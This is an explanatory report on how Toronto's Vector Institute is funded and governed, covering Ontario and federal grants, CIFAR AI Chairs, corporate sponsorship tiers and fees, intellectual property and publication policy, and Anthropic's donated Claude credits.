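# How the Vector Institute is funded and governed: Ontario, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and corporate sponsors

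## What the Vector Institute is and what its accounts show

The Vector Institute is a not-for-profit artificial intelligence (AI) research institute in Toronto. It works mainly on machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It also funds students, works with companies and hospitals that want to use AI, and runs computing clusters for researchers. Vector Institute's *Financial Statements* (2023) for the year to March 2018 describe it as a corporation without share capital, formed on February 9, 2017 under the Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act. It has no shareholders, so no funder owns part of it and any surplus stays in the institute.

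The Vector Institute launched publicly at the end of March 2017. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Vector aims to build an AI supercluster* (2017), researchers in Toronto and Montreal had pioneered much of the science, but momentum had recently moved to the United States and elsewhere. The founders wanted to train more graduates in the field than any other institution in the world and help Canadian firms profit from the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who then divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, became chief scientific advisor.

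Vector's accounts cover only part of what its research community costs, because its Faculty Members are mostly professors employed by universities, and universities also teach the 28 master's programs that Vector recognizes. Faculty Members gain computing power, colleagues and contact with industry through Vector. Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* reports 57 of them, and all 14 who joined that year hold posts at Ontario universities. Forty-one of the 57 are Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, researchers with multi-year federal funding who belong to one of Canada's three National AI Institutes (Vector, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton).

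Vector receives money from the province of Ontario, the federal government and industry sponsors. The federal money comes through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy (PCAIS), a program begun in 2017 for AI research, talent and commercialization. The strategy's talent and research money reaches Vector through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity. Its commercialization money comes directly from a federal department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). Industry sponsors are companies that pay for membership at a set level and receive services in return.

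### Money announced, received and recognized

At the launch, Ontario pledged $50 million, Ottawa up to $40 million, and 31 companies a combined $80 million over ten years. All amounts here are in Canadian dollars, and Vector's fiscal year ends on March 31. Such pledges are maximums or promises, often spread over many years, so they are a poor guide to an institute's income in any single year.

Cash received is a different figure, and recognized revenue, the amount counted as income in a given year's accounts, is a third. Cash and revenue differ because of an accounting rule called the deferral method, which Vector's early accounts describe. If a funder restricts money to a purpose, Vector counts it as revenue only in the year it spends the money on that purpose. Until then, the balance sheet lists the money as a liability called "deferred contributions". Unrestricted money counts as revenue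 as soon as it arrives or falls due.

Ontario's first grants show how much these figures can differ. By March 31, 2017, seven weeks after incorporation, Vector had $30 million in the bank and had recognized none of it as revenue. Vector Institute's *Financial Statements* (2023) for 2018-19 record a further $10.0 million received into the deferred pool in 2017-18 and $21.6 million in 2018-19. The next year only $0.2 million came in, but Vector Institute's *Financial Statements* (2020) for 2019-20 show that Vector recognized $10.3 million of revenue from Ontario, nearly all of it from cash it already held. Of the $61.8 million the pool received over the whole period, Vector recognized $24.2 million as Ontario revenue, set aside $8.8 million for equipment and premises, and still held $28.7 million in March 2020.

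The timing of payments affects how much control a funder has over Vector. A government that pays as the work is done can easily cut off the institute's funding next spring. If it has paid three years ahead, it cannot easily do that, but it can still enforce the terms of its grant.

### Where the money came from in 2024-25

The Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials* shows revenue of $36.87 million for the year to March 2025, up from $35.33 million the year before. These are the latest audited figures available. In July 2026, the archive on the institute's *Annual Reports* page had no statements labelled 2025-26.

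| Revenue, $ million | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | Share of 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 6.55 | 8.09 | 22% |
| Federal: talent and research | 9.37 | 9.15 | 25% |
| Federal: commercialization | 5.00 | 5.00 | 14% |
| Industry sponsors | 9.92 | 9.08 | 25% |
| Investment income | 2.55 | 2.23 | 6% |
| Other revenue | 0.83 | 2.58 | 7% |
| Past equipment grants and loan recovery | 1.12 | 0.74 | 2% |
| Total | 35.33 | 36.87 | 100% |

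(Shares are rounded and add to slightly more than 100.)

Government funding, the sum of the first three lines, was $22.24 million in 2024-25, or 60% of the $36.87 million total. In 2023-24 it was $20.91 million, or 59%. Ottawa alone supplied 38% in 2024-25, more than Ontario and much more than all the sponsors combined.

The public share may be slightly above 60%. Most of the last line consists of grants that Vector received earlier for equipment and now counts as revenue as the equipment wears out. In the first three years, those sums came out of the pool of unspent grants. If the later ones did too, the public share rises to about 62%. Investment income is what Vector earns on its own savings, so it isn't attributed to any funder.

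Between the two years, revenue from Ontario grew by $1.54 million, almost exactly as much as total revenue. Sponsors' payments fell by $0.83 million, and "other revenue" tripled.

### Eight years of revenue

The archived accounts cover a longer period. The figures for 2021-22 and 2022-23 come from the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023). The table omits 2020-21.

| Year to March | Ontario, $ million | Federal, $ million | Industry, $ million | Government share of revenue | Industry share of revenue |
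|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.78 | 2.00 | 7.75 | 45% | 52% |
| 2019 | 9.16 | 5.82 | 12.52 | 51% | 42% |
| 2020 | 10.28 | 5.54 | 8.71 | 58% | 32% |
| 2022 | 11.29 | 9.36 | 9.65 | 61% | 29% |
| 2023 | 4.62 | 12.22 | 9.53 | 56% | 32% |
| 2024 | 6.55 | 14.37 | 9.92 | 59% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8.09 | 14.15 | 9.08 | 60% | 25% |

In its first full year, Vector recognized more revenue from companies than from the Ontario and federal governments combined. By 2025 the companies' share had halved, as federal funding grew from $2 million to more than $14 million a year. Companies have paid between $9 million and $10 million a year since 2022, somewhat more than the $8 million a year that the launch pledge implied.

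Revenue from Ontario varies the most from year to year. It fell from $11.3 million to $4.6 million in 2022-23, after Vector had run down its prepaid grants from $28.7 million in March 2020 to $5.1 million two years later. Under the accounting rule, such a drop may reflect a payment that the province made and Vector spent years earlier, so it is weak evidence that Ontario had lost interest.

### What Vector spent

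Spending rose much faster than revenue in 2024-25, by 26%, to $42.74 million.

| Spending, $ million | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | Share of 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research operations and academic partnerships | 12.21 | 12.64 | 30% |
| Technology adoption: industry innovation | 4.87 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Technology adoption: health | 1.68 | 1.69 | 4% |
| Business acceleration: AI engineering | 4.46 | 5.60 | 13% |
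| Business acceleration: technology | 2.54 | 2.94 | 7% |
| Thought leadership | 2.49 | 2.89 | 7% |
| General and administration | 3.68 | 4.30 | 10% |
| PAICE | – | 5.42 | 13% |
| Amortization and loan costs | 2.04 | 1.94 | 5% |
| Total | 33.97 | 42.74 | 100% |

(Vector's web page prints a loan charge of $20,474 in the 2025 column. The column adds up only without it, and the charge matches one in the previous year's accounts, so the table counts it in 2023-24.)

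Research is the largest single spending line, but the four lines for technology adoption and business acceleration total more, at $15.54 million or 36% of spending. They grew by 15% in the year, while research grew by 4%. These figures alone don't show that Vector is mainly a consultancy for business, because its AI engineers also build software and run experiments for researchers, and universities pay most of the cost of professors' salaries, the largest expense in academic research. Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* counts 962 researchers in its community, from professors to undergraduates. The research line comes to about $13,000 for each of them, which is too little to cover a salary.

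The accounts list "thought leadership" as a separate expense. In its annual report for the previous year, the Vector Institute (2024) used the term for media work, policy advice and advocacy, including the case it made to policymakers for more federal spending on computing. The separate category also complicates comparisons over time. The earlier report put administration for 2023-24 at $5.71 million, while the later accounts put it at $3.68 million for the same year, because Vector had redrawn its expense categories and given thought leadership its own.

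### The deficit, PAICE and the reserves

Vector had revenue of $36.87 million and spending of $42.74 million in 2024-25, leaving a deficit of $5.87 million after a surplus of $1.37 million the year before. Most of the deficit appears to come from the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE), a federally funded program to give researchers more computing power. PAICE includes Killarney, a national cluster that Vector launched in 2025-26. Vector recorded $5.42 million of PAICE costs in 2024-25 and none under that name the year before. Without them, the deficit would have been $0.45 million, assuming that revenue includes no PAICE income. The remaining deficit arose because Vector's other costs grew by 10% while its revenue grew by 4%.

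The gap in the accounts for a federally funded program is most likely due to timing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a contribution agreement to pay Vector up to $19,728,023 for a new AI research cluster. A contribution agreement is a federal contract that pays for stated activities up to a maximum amount and until an end date. This one runs from April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2029, so it began the day after the 2024-25 fiscal year closed.

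The rest of the accounts fits that reading. Under the deferral method, a restricted grant that covered the PAICE costs would have appeared as revenue in the same year, offsetting them. Vector reported no PAICE revenue. Its "other revenue" rose by $1.75 million, but even if all of that were PAICE money, it would cover only a third of the cost. Vector also had not recorded a large claim on Ottawa for repayment, since its accounts receivable rose only from $2.12 million to $2.19 million.

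Vector's published tables for 2024-25 do not include the notes that would normally explain the figures. From the figures alone, Vector seems to have covered most of the first PAICE costs itself. Only the 2025-26 accounts can show whether it later recovered any of that money under the federal agreement.

Vector could afford to wait, because it had roughly $43 million available to spend, or about a year of spending at the 2024-25 rate. Nearly all of this was in cash and short-term investments. Its net assets, what it owns less what it owes, were $48.4 million in March 2025, down from $54.3 million, but about $5.5 million of that was in equipment and premises. The balance sheet classes all the net assets as unrestricted, meaning no funder has tied them to a purpose.

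Vector is unlikely to lose all its funding at once, but it could lose one group of funders. If every government grant ended and Vector kept spending at the same rate, it would run short by about $28 million a year and its reserve would last about eighteen months. If all the sponsors left instead, the shortfall would be about $15 million a year and the reserve would last nearly three years. In practice, Vector would cut costs and last longer in either case.

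The origin of the reserve complicates that picture. In 2017-18 Vector's surplus was $7,783,693, and its income from industry and investments was $7,783,694. Government grants therefore matched the running costs to within a dollar, and the companies' money went into savings. The pattern roughly held for the next two years. By March 2020 Vector had recognized $29.0 million from industry since its founding, and its net assets were $29.1 million. This is largely because Vector counts restricted grants as revenue only as it spends them, while it seems to have counted sponsors' payments at once. Money is also interchangeable once it is in the bank, but Vector could not have built the reserve from restricted grants, and sponsors' payments were by far its largest source of other income.

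Vector's net assets passed $51 million in March 2022, rose slightly for two years and then fell. Its deferred contributions, which are public money paid in advance, also protected it in the past, but they fell from $41.1 million in March 2019 to $0.8 million in March 2025. Vector now depends on governments continuing to pay each year, and it has about a year's spending in reserve if they are late.

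## Government money: Ontario's grants and the federal AI strategy

### Ontario's founding grant and the 2018 cut

Ontario's own launch announcement, which Insurance-Canada.ca's *Ontario Opens World-Leading Artificial Intelligence Institute* reproduces, confirms that its founding grant to Vector was $50 million.

In the fall of 2017 the province, then under a Liberal government, promised Vector another $30 million over three years to help universities produce more master's graduates in AI. The goal was 1,000 graduates a year within five years. The promise was part of Ontario's bid to host a new Amazon headquarters, according to BetaKit's *Vector Institute knew about provincial AI funding cuts in the fall*.

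The Progressive Conservatives won the provincial election in June 2018, and that fall they reduced the program to $10 million. Garth Gibson, then Vector's president, told BetaKit that the government had also asked for a sharper focus on Ontario's AI workforce. Vector had not yet launched the program and did not choose the first scholarship winners until December, so no student lost an award.

The cut became public in May 2019, when the government was trying to close an $11.7 billion deficit. Global News' *Ontario government cuts $24 million in funding* reported that Vector had been due $30 million but "got $10 million last year". The $30 million was to cover three years, so Vector lost $20 million in total, not per year.

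Vector's accounts support this reading. The founding grant and the smaller master's program add up to $60 million, and Vector had received $61.8 million from Ontario by March 2020. The full program would have brought the total to about $80 million, so the cut removed a quarter of what the province had promised.

The cut did little immediate damage to Vector, which told BetaKit that no jobs would be lost and that its other work would continue. Ontario had budgeted nothing for Vector in 2019-20, but the institute still had tens of millions of dollars from earlier grants to spend. CIFAR fared worse, because Ontario stopped its five-year, $4 million grant after the first payment.

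### Ontario's funding since 2023

The same Progressive Conservative government later gave Vector a new grant. In June 2023 it announced up to $77 million for Vector and the Ontario Centre of Innovation. The Centre's *Ontario Supporting More Innovation in Growing Tech Sector* (2023) puts Vector's share at up to $27 million. The other $50 million was for the Centre, which helps small and medium-sized companies develop and adopt new technology.

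The announcement gave no end date for Vector's grant. Vector recognized a total of $14.6 million of revenue from Ontario over that fiscal year and the next. Even if all of it came from the new grant, $12.4 million of the maximum would have remained in March 2025, enough for about a year and a half at the 2024-25 rate. Vector still thanked Ontario as one of its funders in its report for the year to March 2026.

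The purpose of the money has changed since 2017. Ontario's early grants paid to set up the institute and train graduates. The 2023 grant pays Vector to connect companies with its engineers and researchers so that more companies adopt AI, and to make smaller businesses more competitive.

Ontario's money comes from two ministries. The Ministry of Economic Development, Job Creation and Trade pays for core programs, scholarships, workforce development and support for new AI master's programs, according to the Vector Institute. The Ministry of Colleges and Universities pays for Smart Health, Vector's health initiative.

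Scholarships are a modest part of Vector's budget. In 2025-26 Vector awarded $17,500 each to 120 graduate students, or $2.1 million in total. The master's programs it recognizes produced 1,113 graduates that year. This exceeded the goal of 1,000 that the Liberals had set before their successors cut the budget by two-thirds. Universities might have expanded these programs anyway as demand for AI skills grew, so the number of graduates is weak evidence of what the province's money achieved.

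### Federal research money and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

Ottawa also began funding Vector in 2017. The first phase of the federal strategy had $125 million for CIFAR's national programs and all three institutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. At the launch, Canadian Healthcare Technology put Vector's share at up to $40 million, while CFJC Today's *Ottawa and Ontario invest up to $100M in new artificial intelligence institute* (2017) put it at up to $50 million. The lower figure fits the budget better, because an equal three-way split of the whole $125 million would have given each institute less than $42 million.

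The second phase began in 2021 and is much larger. Ottawa committed $443.8 million in its 2021 budget and another $174 million in its 2024 Fall Economic Statement. Less than half of this is for CIFAR and the three institutes. The rest pays for computing for researchers, work on technical standards, groups of companies that develop technology together, and other projects.

CIFAR receives $208 million over ten years, ending in 2030-31. It spends much of this on the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, five-year awards that help universities and institutes pay for professors and their labs. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) put the budget for the Chairs at $162.2 million. In May 2026 CIFAR committed the last $24 million of that budget to 42 professors at nine universities, which brought the number of Chairs to 143.

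CIFAR makes these awards, so the federal department does not choose which professors to fund. Vector includes the Chairs program in its federal research revenue, which was $9.15 million in 2024-25, so at least some of the money reaches the professors through Vector.

The last batch of awards averaged about $570,000 per Chair, or $114,000 a year. At that rate, the Vector Institute's 44 Chairs in 2024-25 would have accounted for roughly $5 million of that revenue. The remaining $4 million or so would have paid for other research and training.

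Vector has recently relied less on the program to expand. In 2024-25, all but three of its 47 Faculty Members were Chairs. A year later it had 57 Faculty Members but only 41 Chairs, since 13 of the 14 professors who joined had no Chair. One likely reason is that CIFAR had little money left to award. Vector also gained little from the final batch of awards, because three-quarters went to researchers at Amii, leaving about ten for Vector and Mila together.

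In July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes asked Ottawa for another $186 million to extend the program to 2036. They warned that Canada would soon have no means of recruiting more AI researchers. Ottawa announced a broader update of its AI strategy instead of agreeing at once.

### Federal money for commercialization

ISED's commercialization agreement with Vector, number 514399, dates from early 2022. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada at first agreed to pay up to $20 million by March 31, 2026. In March 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada raised the maximum to $28 million and extended the agreement to March 31, 2027. (The original register entry has a start date in February 2021, but also records that the parties signed in the last quarter of 2021-22. The amended entry corrects the start to February 2022.)

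These sums match an equal split among the three institutes. The 2021 budget set aside $60 million for them, with a published limit of $20 million each. The Fall Economic Statement added $24 million, and Vector's maximum rose by $8 million, a third of that. The equal split of the later money is an inference from the matching amounts.

The dates match less well, because Ottawa spread the extra $24 million over three years, to March 2028, while Vector's agreement ends a year earlier. Since the new maximum includes a full third of the $24 million, Vector seems able to claim that share in two years instead of three.

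Vector does not have to repay this money, but it must spend it on helping businesses, hospitals, non-profits and public agencies develop, use or sell AI. Some of it pays for FastLane, Vector's program for startups, which had more than 294 active companies in March 2026. One of them, PAVE AI, used the program to build models that read vehicle identification numbers and odometers, a task it had previously done by hand.

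A second federal body, the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario (FedDev Ontario), pays Vector to work with startups. The register of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists two of these agreements. One, worth $3.5 million for health AI, matches HealthSpark in amount and purpose. HealthSpark gives young health companies training, mentors and help from Vector's engineers. MedMe Health, for example, used it to test whether an AI agent that handles pharmacies' phone calls might give medical advice by mistake or mishandle private information. The other agreement supports startups in four industries.

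| Federal funder | Maximum, $ million | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISED | 28.0 | February 2022 to March 2027 | Help organizations develop, adopt and commercialize AI |
| FedDev Ontario | 3.5 | June 2024 to March 2027 | Bring AI into health care |
| FedDev Ontario | 4.0 | April 2025 to March 2029 | Help startups in energy, mobility, manufacturing and biotech |

Under a different arrangement, the National Research Council, the federal research agency, pays Vector to place AI staff in private companies. Vector hires and supervises about two full-time staff for each participating company and lends them to it, according to an entry in the register of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

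The ISED agreement and the HealthSpark money both end on March 31, 2027. CIFAR has funded all current Chairs until at least that month, and the newest ones until 2031. Of these commitments, the ISED agreement matters most to Vector's budget because it supplied 14% of revenue in 2024-25.

### What AI for All changes

The federal government launched AI for All on June 4, 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises $130 million for commercialization programs across the three institutes. The money will support "founders-in-residence", entrepreneurs who build companies from research.

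The government also promised to raise the number of Chairs from 130 to nearly 200. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* puts the starting figure at 143, the total after the May awards. Counting from 143, the increase is under 60, not the roughly 70 McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

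The strategy does not set Vector's share of the new Chairs or of the $130 million. An equal three-way split of the money would give Vector about $43 million, roughly 50% more than the maximum under its current ISED agreement. But the strategy gives no period for the spending, so the yearly amount could be higher or lower than it is now.

It is also less safe than before to assume equal shares, because Ottawa has begun to give the institutes separate tasks. In September, McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* that Amii is to run a $13 million national program to teach Canadians about AI. Mila is to lead work on open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt) and was negotiating for funding that the minister put in the tens of millions. McLauchlan mentioned no such task for Vector.

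Vector could gain from other parts of the strategy. The government promised $500 million to expand the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, the program under which FedDev Ontario made its $4 million agreement with Vector. But Vector would have to compete with many other organizations for that money.

The strategy leans toward commercialization, though perhaps less than it appears from its figures, which include a budget for the commercialization programs but not for the Chairs. If each Chair costs as much as those in the last batch, 200 Chairs would cost about $114 million for a five-year term. That is close to the $130 million for commercialization, but much of it would only renew existing posts.

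Federal funding has been steadier than Ontario's so far. Ottawa added money to the strategy in 2021, 2024 and 2026. But the Liberals have governed federally throughout, so the strategy has not yet gone through a change of government like the one that preceded Ontario's cut.

### What the funders expect in return

The federal register lists the expected results of each agreement. ISED expects Vector's partners to create new products or methods, improve their ability to use AI and train their employees. It also expects wider economic and social benefits. FedDev Ontario expects companies in southern Ontario to grow and to invest in new technology. The entries set no numerical targets and do not mention scientific publications. CIFAR's money, by contrast, is meant to attract, keep and train researchers.

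Vector has published yearly figures on Ontario's AI economy since 2020, with help from the consulting firm Deloitte. The figures cover the outcomes the province wanted from its grants, such as jobs, new companies and AI adoption, though Vector's annual reports do not describe the figures as conditions of funding.

| Measure for Ontario | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| AI jobs created | 17,196 | 5,813 |
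| AI jobs retained | 39,327 | 23,305 |
| Well-paying jobs for graduates of AI-related programs | 5,605 | 2,371 |
| New AI companies | 70 | 121 |
| AI companies that moved to Ontario | 27 | 38 |
| Venture capital and other private investment, $ billion | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Surveyed companies that carried out their plans to use or sell AI | 70% | 75% |

These are poor measures of Vector's own performance. Job creation fell by two-thirds in 2025-26 while investment rose by half, and a single institute with a budget of about $40 million is unlikely to have caused either change. Vector's leaders have also used the figures selectively. In the 2024-25 report, the president, Glenda Crisp, highlighted that job creation had doubled. A year later, she and the board chair, Ed Clark, wrote about growth in investment, new companies and demand for AI skills, but neither mentioned the fall in job creation.

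Counts of Vector's own work are more useful to a funder. In 2025-26 the institute took 92 new companies into FastLane and trained 5,343 people from industry. It also reported that 91% of employed graduates from its recognized master's programs had stayed in Ontario. Even these figures measure activity better than effect, because without Vector some of the companies would still have succeeded and many of the graduates would still have stayed.

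The terms of the grants influence Vector more than the published measures do, because the terms limit how it can spend the money. Vector cannot move ISED's money into basic research. Since 2023, Ontario, ISED and FedDev Ontario have together promised up to $42.5 million in new money to help companies adopt or sell AI. The main exception is the federal money for a computing cluster, which serves researchers.

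In 2024-25, Vector still received nearly twice as much federal revenue for talent and research as for commercialization. It spent $12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships, about $3.5 million more than the federal research money covered. Vector's founders wanted from the start to help Canadian companies profit from AI. The grants have pushed Vector further in that direction and left research without an obvious commercial use more dependent on CIFAR.

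## Corporate sponsors: who they are, what they pay and what they get

### Who the sponsors are

Industry sponsors supplied a quarter of Vector's revenue in 2024-25, and Vector ranks them by how much they pay. According to Vector, nine companies held the top level, Platinum, in 2025-26. Five are banks: BMO, CIBC, RBC, Scotiabank and TD. The others are Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the grocery and pharmacy company Loblaw, and Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers and other professionals.

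The 18 Gold sponsors include consulting and accounting firms (Accenture, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), telecom companies (Bell, TELUS and South Korea's KT), the drug makers Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim, and the car-parts manufacturer Magna. The two Silver sponsors are the builder EllisDon and the manufacturer Linamar. The 19 Bronze sponsors are mostly startups, including Cohere, a Toronto developer of large language models. The Vector Institute's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2026) allows foreign companies to be sponsors if they have significant AI research facilities in Canada.

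Most of the large founding sponsors have stayed. The Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017) lists 23 companies above the Bronze level. The institute's *Who we work with* also lists Google, the railway CN and the French technology company Thales as founders, which makes 26. Two insurers, Intact and Manulife, did not join the founders' 2022 renewal. Shopify, the e-commerce company, renewed until 2027 but is missing from the 2025-26 list. Hitachi Rail has replaced Thales, whose rail signalling business it bought in 2024.

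Two founding sponsors, Accenture and Magna, have moved from Platinum to Gold, while a third, CIBC, moved up from Gold in August 2024. Six Gold sponsors have joined since the founding: Bell, Boehringer Ingelheim, Canadian Tire, KT, Roche and Unilever. Turnover has been much higher at the Bronze level, where only three of the original eight companies remain. One of the other five, Layer 6, is now TD's AI research lab.

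The Vector Institute reported 32 larger sponsors (those above Bronze) in 2024-25. The next year's list has 29, with one fewer at Platinum and two fewer at Gold.

### What they pay

The only fees that Vector appears to have published date from the 2017 launch.

| Level | Pledge in 2017 | Implied yearly fee | Sponsors at launch | Sponsors in 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $5 million | $500,000 | 10 | 9 |
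| Gold | $2.5 million | $250,000 | 11 | 18 |
| Silver | $500,000 | $50,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Bronze | $20,000 a year | $20,000 | 8 | 19 |

The yearly fees in the table are based on the assumption that the three larger pledges covered ten years. Vector did not state this for each level, but the total it announced, "over $80 million over ten years", supports it. Ten years of payments from all 31 companies would come to $80.1 million.

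In June 2022, 24 founding sponsors extended their agreements by five years, to 2027, for about $40 million, according to the Vector Institute's *Ontario strengthens its AI Ecosystem leadership position* (2022). At the 2017 fees, those companies would pay $39.3 million over five years, which is close to the announced total.

The fit is looser for 2024-25, when the 32 sponsors would have owed $10.1 million and Vector recorded $9.08 million from industry. About a third of the gap arose because Unilever joined only in the last month of the fiscal year and CIBC paid the Platinum fee for only part of the year. Some companies may also have negotiated discounts. Still, the fees seem to have changed little since 2017, so inflation has made sponsorship cheaper in real terms.

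The year's industry revenue works out to an average of about $284,000 for each of 32 sponsors. That is close to the Gold fee because most of the 32 were Gold sponsors, but it is a poor guide to what any other company pays. A Platinum sponsor pledged ten times as much as a Silver one. The average is also slightly too high, because the revenue includes fees from Bronze sponsors, who are not among the 32.

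The $40 million extension in 2022 seems to have confirmed part of the $80 million announced at the launch, so the two amounts shouldn't be added together. The launch pledges already covered the ten years to 2027, and the extension is half their total. The companies probably signed five-year agreements in 2017 and expected to renew them once. Vector's total for its launch commitments, $135 million "over its first five years", supports this. Subtracting $50 million from Ontario and up to $40 million from Ottawa leaves $45 million from companies. Research Money's *Vector Institute aims to play key role in Canada's bid* reported close to $90 million from 34 companies soon after the launch, so $45 million would be five years' worth.

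At these fees, Vector does not depend heavily on any one sponsor. A Platinum fee equals 1.4% of Vector's 2024-25 revenue, and five banks paying it would together supply about 7%. But many of the sponsorship agreements were extended in 2022 and end in 2027, the same year as Vector's main federal commercialization agreement.

In May 2026, BMO (2026) announced a five-year renewal, and RBC has extended its sponsorship until 2032 (*Royal Bank of Canada extends Vector Institute sponsorship*, 2026). Neither bank disclosed an amount. Among the newer sponsors, Roche has renewed until 2030, according to GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*, and Bell has renewed for another five years, according to Telecompaper's *Bell Canada extends enterprise AI partnership with Vector Institute*. If the fees haven't changed, the loss of one Platinum and two Gold sponsors in 2025-26 would cost Vector about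 $1 million a year.

### What they get

Sponsors receive help with AI projects, training for their employees, and access to potential hires. In 2025-26 Vector ran 17 joint projects with them. Several companies often work on the same project, and some may be competitors, so these projects suit general techniques better than secret products. NVIDIA, for example, joined projects on language models and on using AI to cut data centres' energy use, according to the Vector Institute's *VECTOR SPONSORSHIP FROM NVIDIA RENEWED THROUGH 2027* (2021).

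Training reaches far more people. Vector counted 94,000 hours of "knowledge transfer" to industry partners through events and workshops in 2025-26, up from just over 50,000 the year before. It presumably counts each person's time separately, so a two-hour talk to 100 people would add 200 hours.

Much of the training takes place in bootcamps, short courses in which a company's team builds something with help from Vector's engineers. Hitachi Rail, for example, collects large amounts of data from sensors on tracks and trains, but ordinary analysis often failed to produce accurate warnings that a part needed repair. At a bootcamp, its researchers trained neural networks on similar public data to find readings that depart from the usual pattern over time, then practised running the models on cloud servers.

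The Vector Institute reported no finished product and no reduction in breakdowns, so Hitachi Rail's main gain was employees trained to build such a system. Unilever used a different Vector service to hire a PhD student as an intern, and said his work improved the accuracy of its forecasts by 13% within three months.

Vector chose these success stories for its own annual report, so they may not be typical. Renewals are stronger evidence that sponsors value the services, because 24 of the 26 larger founders agreed to keep paying after five years.

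Recruitment may be the most valuable service. Vector runs an online job board, the Digital Talent Hub. In 2025-26, 79 companies connected to the institute were active on the board, which carried 1,870 job postings. RBC reports that it has recruited 200 AI specialists affiliated with Vector since 2017 and carried out 30 applied projects. If the bank paid $500,000 a year for nine years, its sponsorship cost $22,500 per recruit, assigning no value to the projects and training. RBC would probably have hired some of these people anyway, so the cost of each additional recruit is higher.

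Vector also began a pilot called Senior Search, which looks for experienced candidates for roles that sponsors find hard to fill. The pilot filled 38% of these roles in its first year. Vector did not say how many roles there were, so this could mean three out of eight or 38 out of 100.

Sponsors also get advice, especially on responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and safety. BMO's new agreement includes work on rules for how the bank governs AI. Bruce Ross, who leads AI at RBC, said the bank's partnership with Vector "helps us shape responsible AI standards for the industry".

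Higher sponsorship levels bring better terms, though the Vector Institute's public pages don't set out all the differences. At one of its career fairs, Vector let Silver sponsors bring six representatives and Bronze sponsors four. Startups in FastLane paid $200 for the same terms as Bronze sponsors.

### Who owns the results and who can publish them

Sponsors do not get ownership of Vector's inventions. Vector's policy makes it the first owner of any intellectual property that people create with its premises or computers, in its projects, or as its employees, even if they use its resources for only part of the work. The policy's definition of this property has no exception for sponsors' staff, so it appears to cover an invention that a bank's engineer helps to make in a joint project. The Vector Institute also says that all its sponsorship agreements give it whatever intellectual property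 arises at the institute, but the agreements are not public.

Vector's researchers have the first chance to use an invention. If they did most of the inventing, they have six months to take a free, exclusive licence for a new company of their own. The company becomes the owner of the invention once it has raised $1.5 million or earned $2 million in revenue. In return, Vector can take 2.5% of the company's shares at no cost. Vector can take another 2.5% if the company stops being a Canadian-controlled private company or its yearly revenue reaches $50 million. The second stake is meant to discourage founders from moving the company abroad.

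If the inventors don't want the licence, Vector can offer one to other companies, including sponsors, for royalties, shares or a fee. The inventors receive 60% of the net income if Vector handles and pays for the patents, or 75% if they do so themselves.

A sponsor that wants rights in advance can negotiate a separate sponsored-research agreement with Vector and particular researchers. The agreement covers a specific future project and settles who can commercialize the results. Vector's chief executive must approve it, and the policy favours terms that help Canada's economy and institutions. The terms of these agreements are not public, and Vector's 2025-26 annual report does not include the number of agreements. This is the main gap in the public record, because such an agreement could give a company rights that ordinary sponsorship excludes.

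The policy also guarantees that Vector researchers "remain free to publish". The guarantee covers professors, other affiliated researchers, postdoctoral fellows and students. The policy does not mention Vector's own AI engineers or sponsors' employees, although both work on joint projects. For academic research with outside partners, Vector expects its policy to prevail unless it has agreed otherwise with an affiliated institution, such as a university. A company should therefore not be able to block a professor's paper, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the agreements.

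The policy does not cover data. If a bank brings customer records to a project, the public documents do not specify who owns a model trained on them or whether the bank can restrict what others see. A researcher might therefore be free to publish a method but unable to release the data others would need to check it. Hitachi Rail's team avoided this problem by using public data.

### Support in kind and Anthropic's credits

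Companies also make non-cash contributions to Vector. When TD extended its sponsorship to 2027, it promised both funding and some of its own AI staff for projects that Vector leads (TD, 2022). Vector's published revenue tables don't list non-cash contributions separately, so it is unclear whether the industry total includes any of their value.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, provided a larger example in July 2026, when it committed $10 million to Canadian research institutions. It named eight of them, including Vector, Mila and Amii. Vector's support consists of credits for using Claude. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in the University of Saskatchewan's *USask to receive funding to advance Canadian AI research*, Vector will use the credits for research on trust and safety, health and science.

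Anthropic's statement did not give Vector's share, but Hemmadi (2026), in *Anthropic commits $10M worth of Claude to Canadian research centres*, reported that each of the eight institutions would receive support worth $1 million. The University of Saskatchewan confirmed that amount for itself, and the University of Toronto did the same in the Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*. That leaves $2 million of the $10 million for institutions that Anthropic has yet to name.

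The $1 million in credits has the same stated value as two years of Platinum fees at the 2017 rate. But Vector can't use credits to pay salaries or scholarships, and they save it money only if it would otherwise have paid for Claude. They probably cost Anthropic less than their stated value, since the price of using a model normally includes a profit. Anthropic called the credits donations, and its statement mentions no sponsorship services in return.

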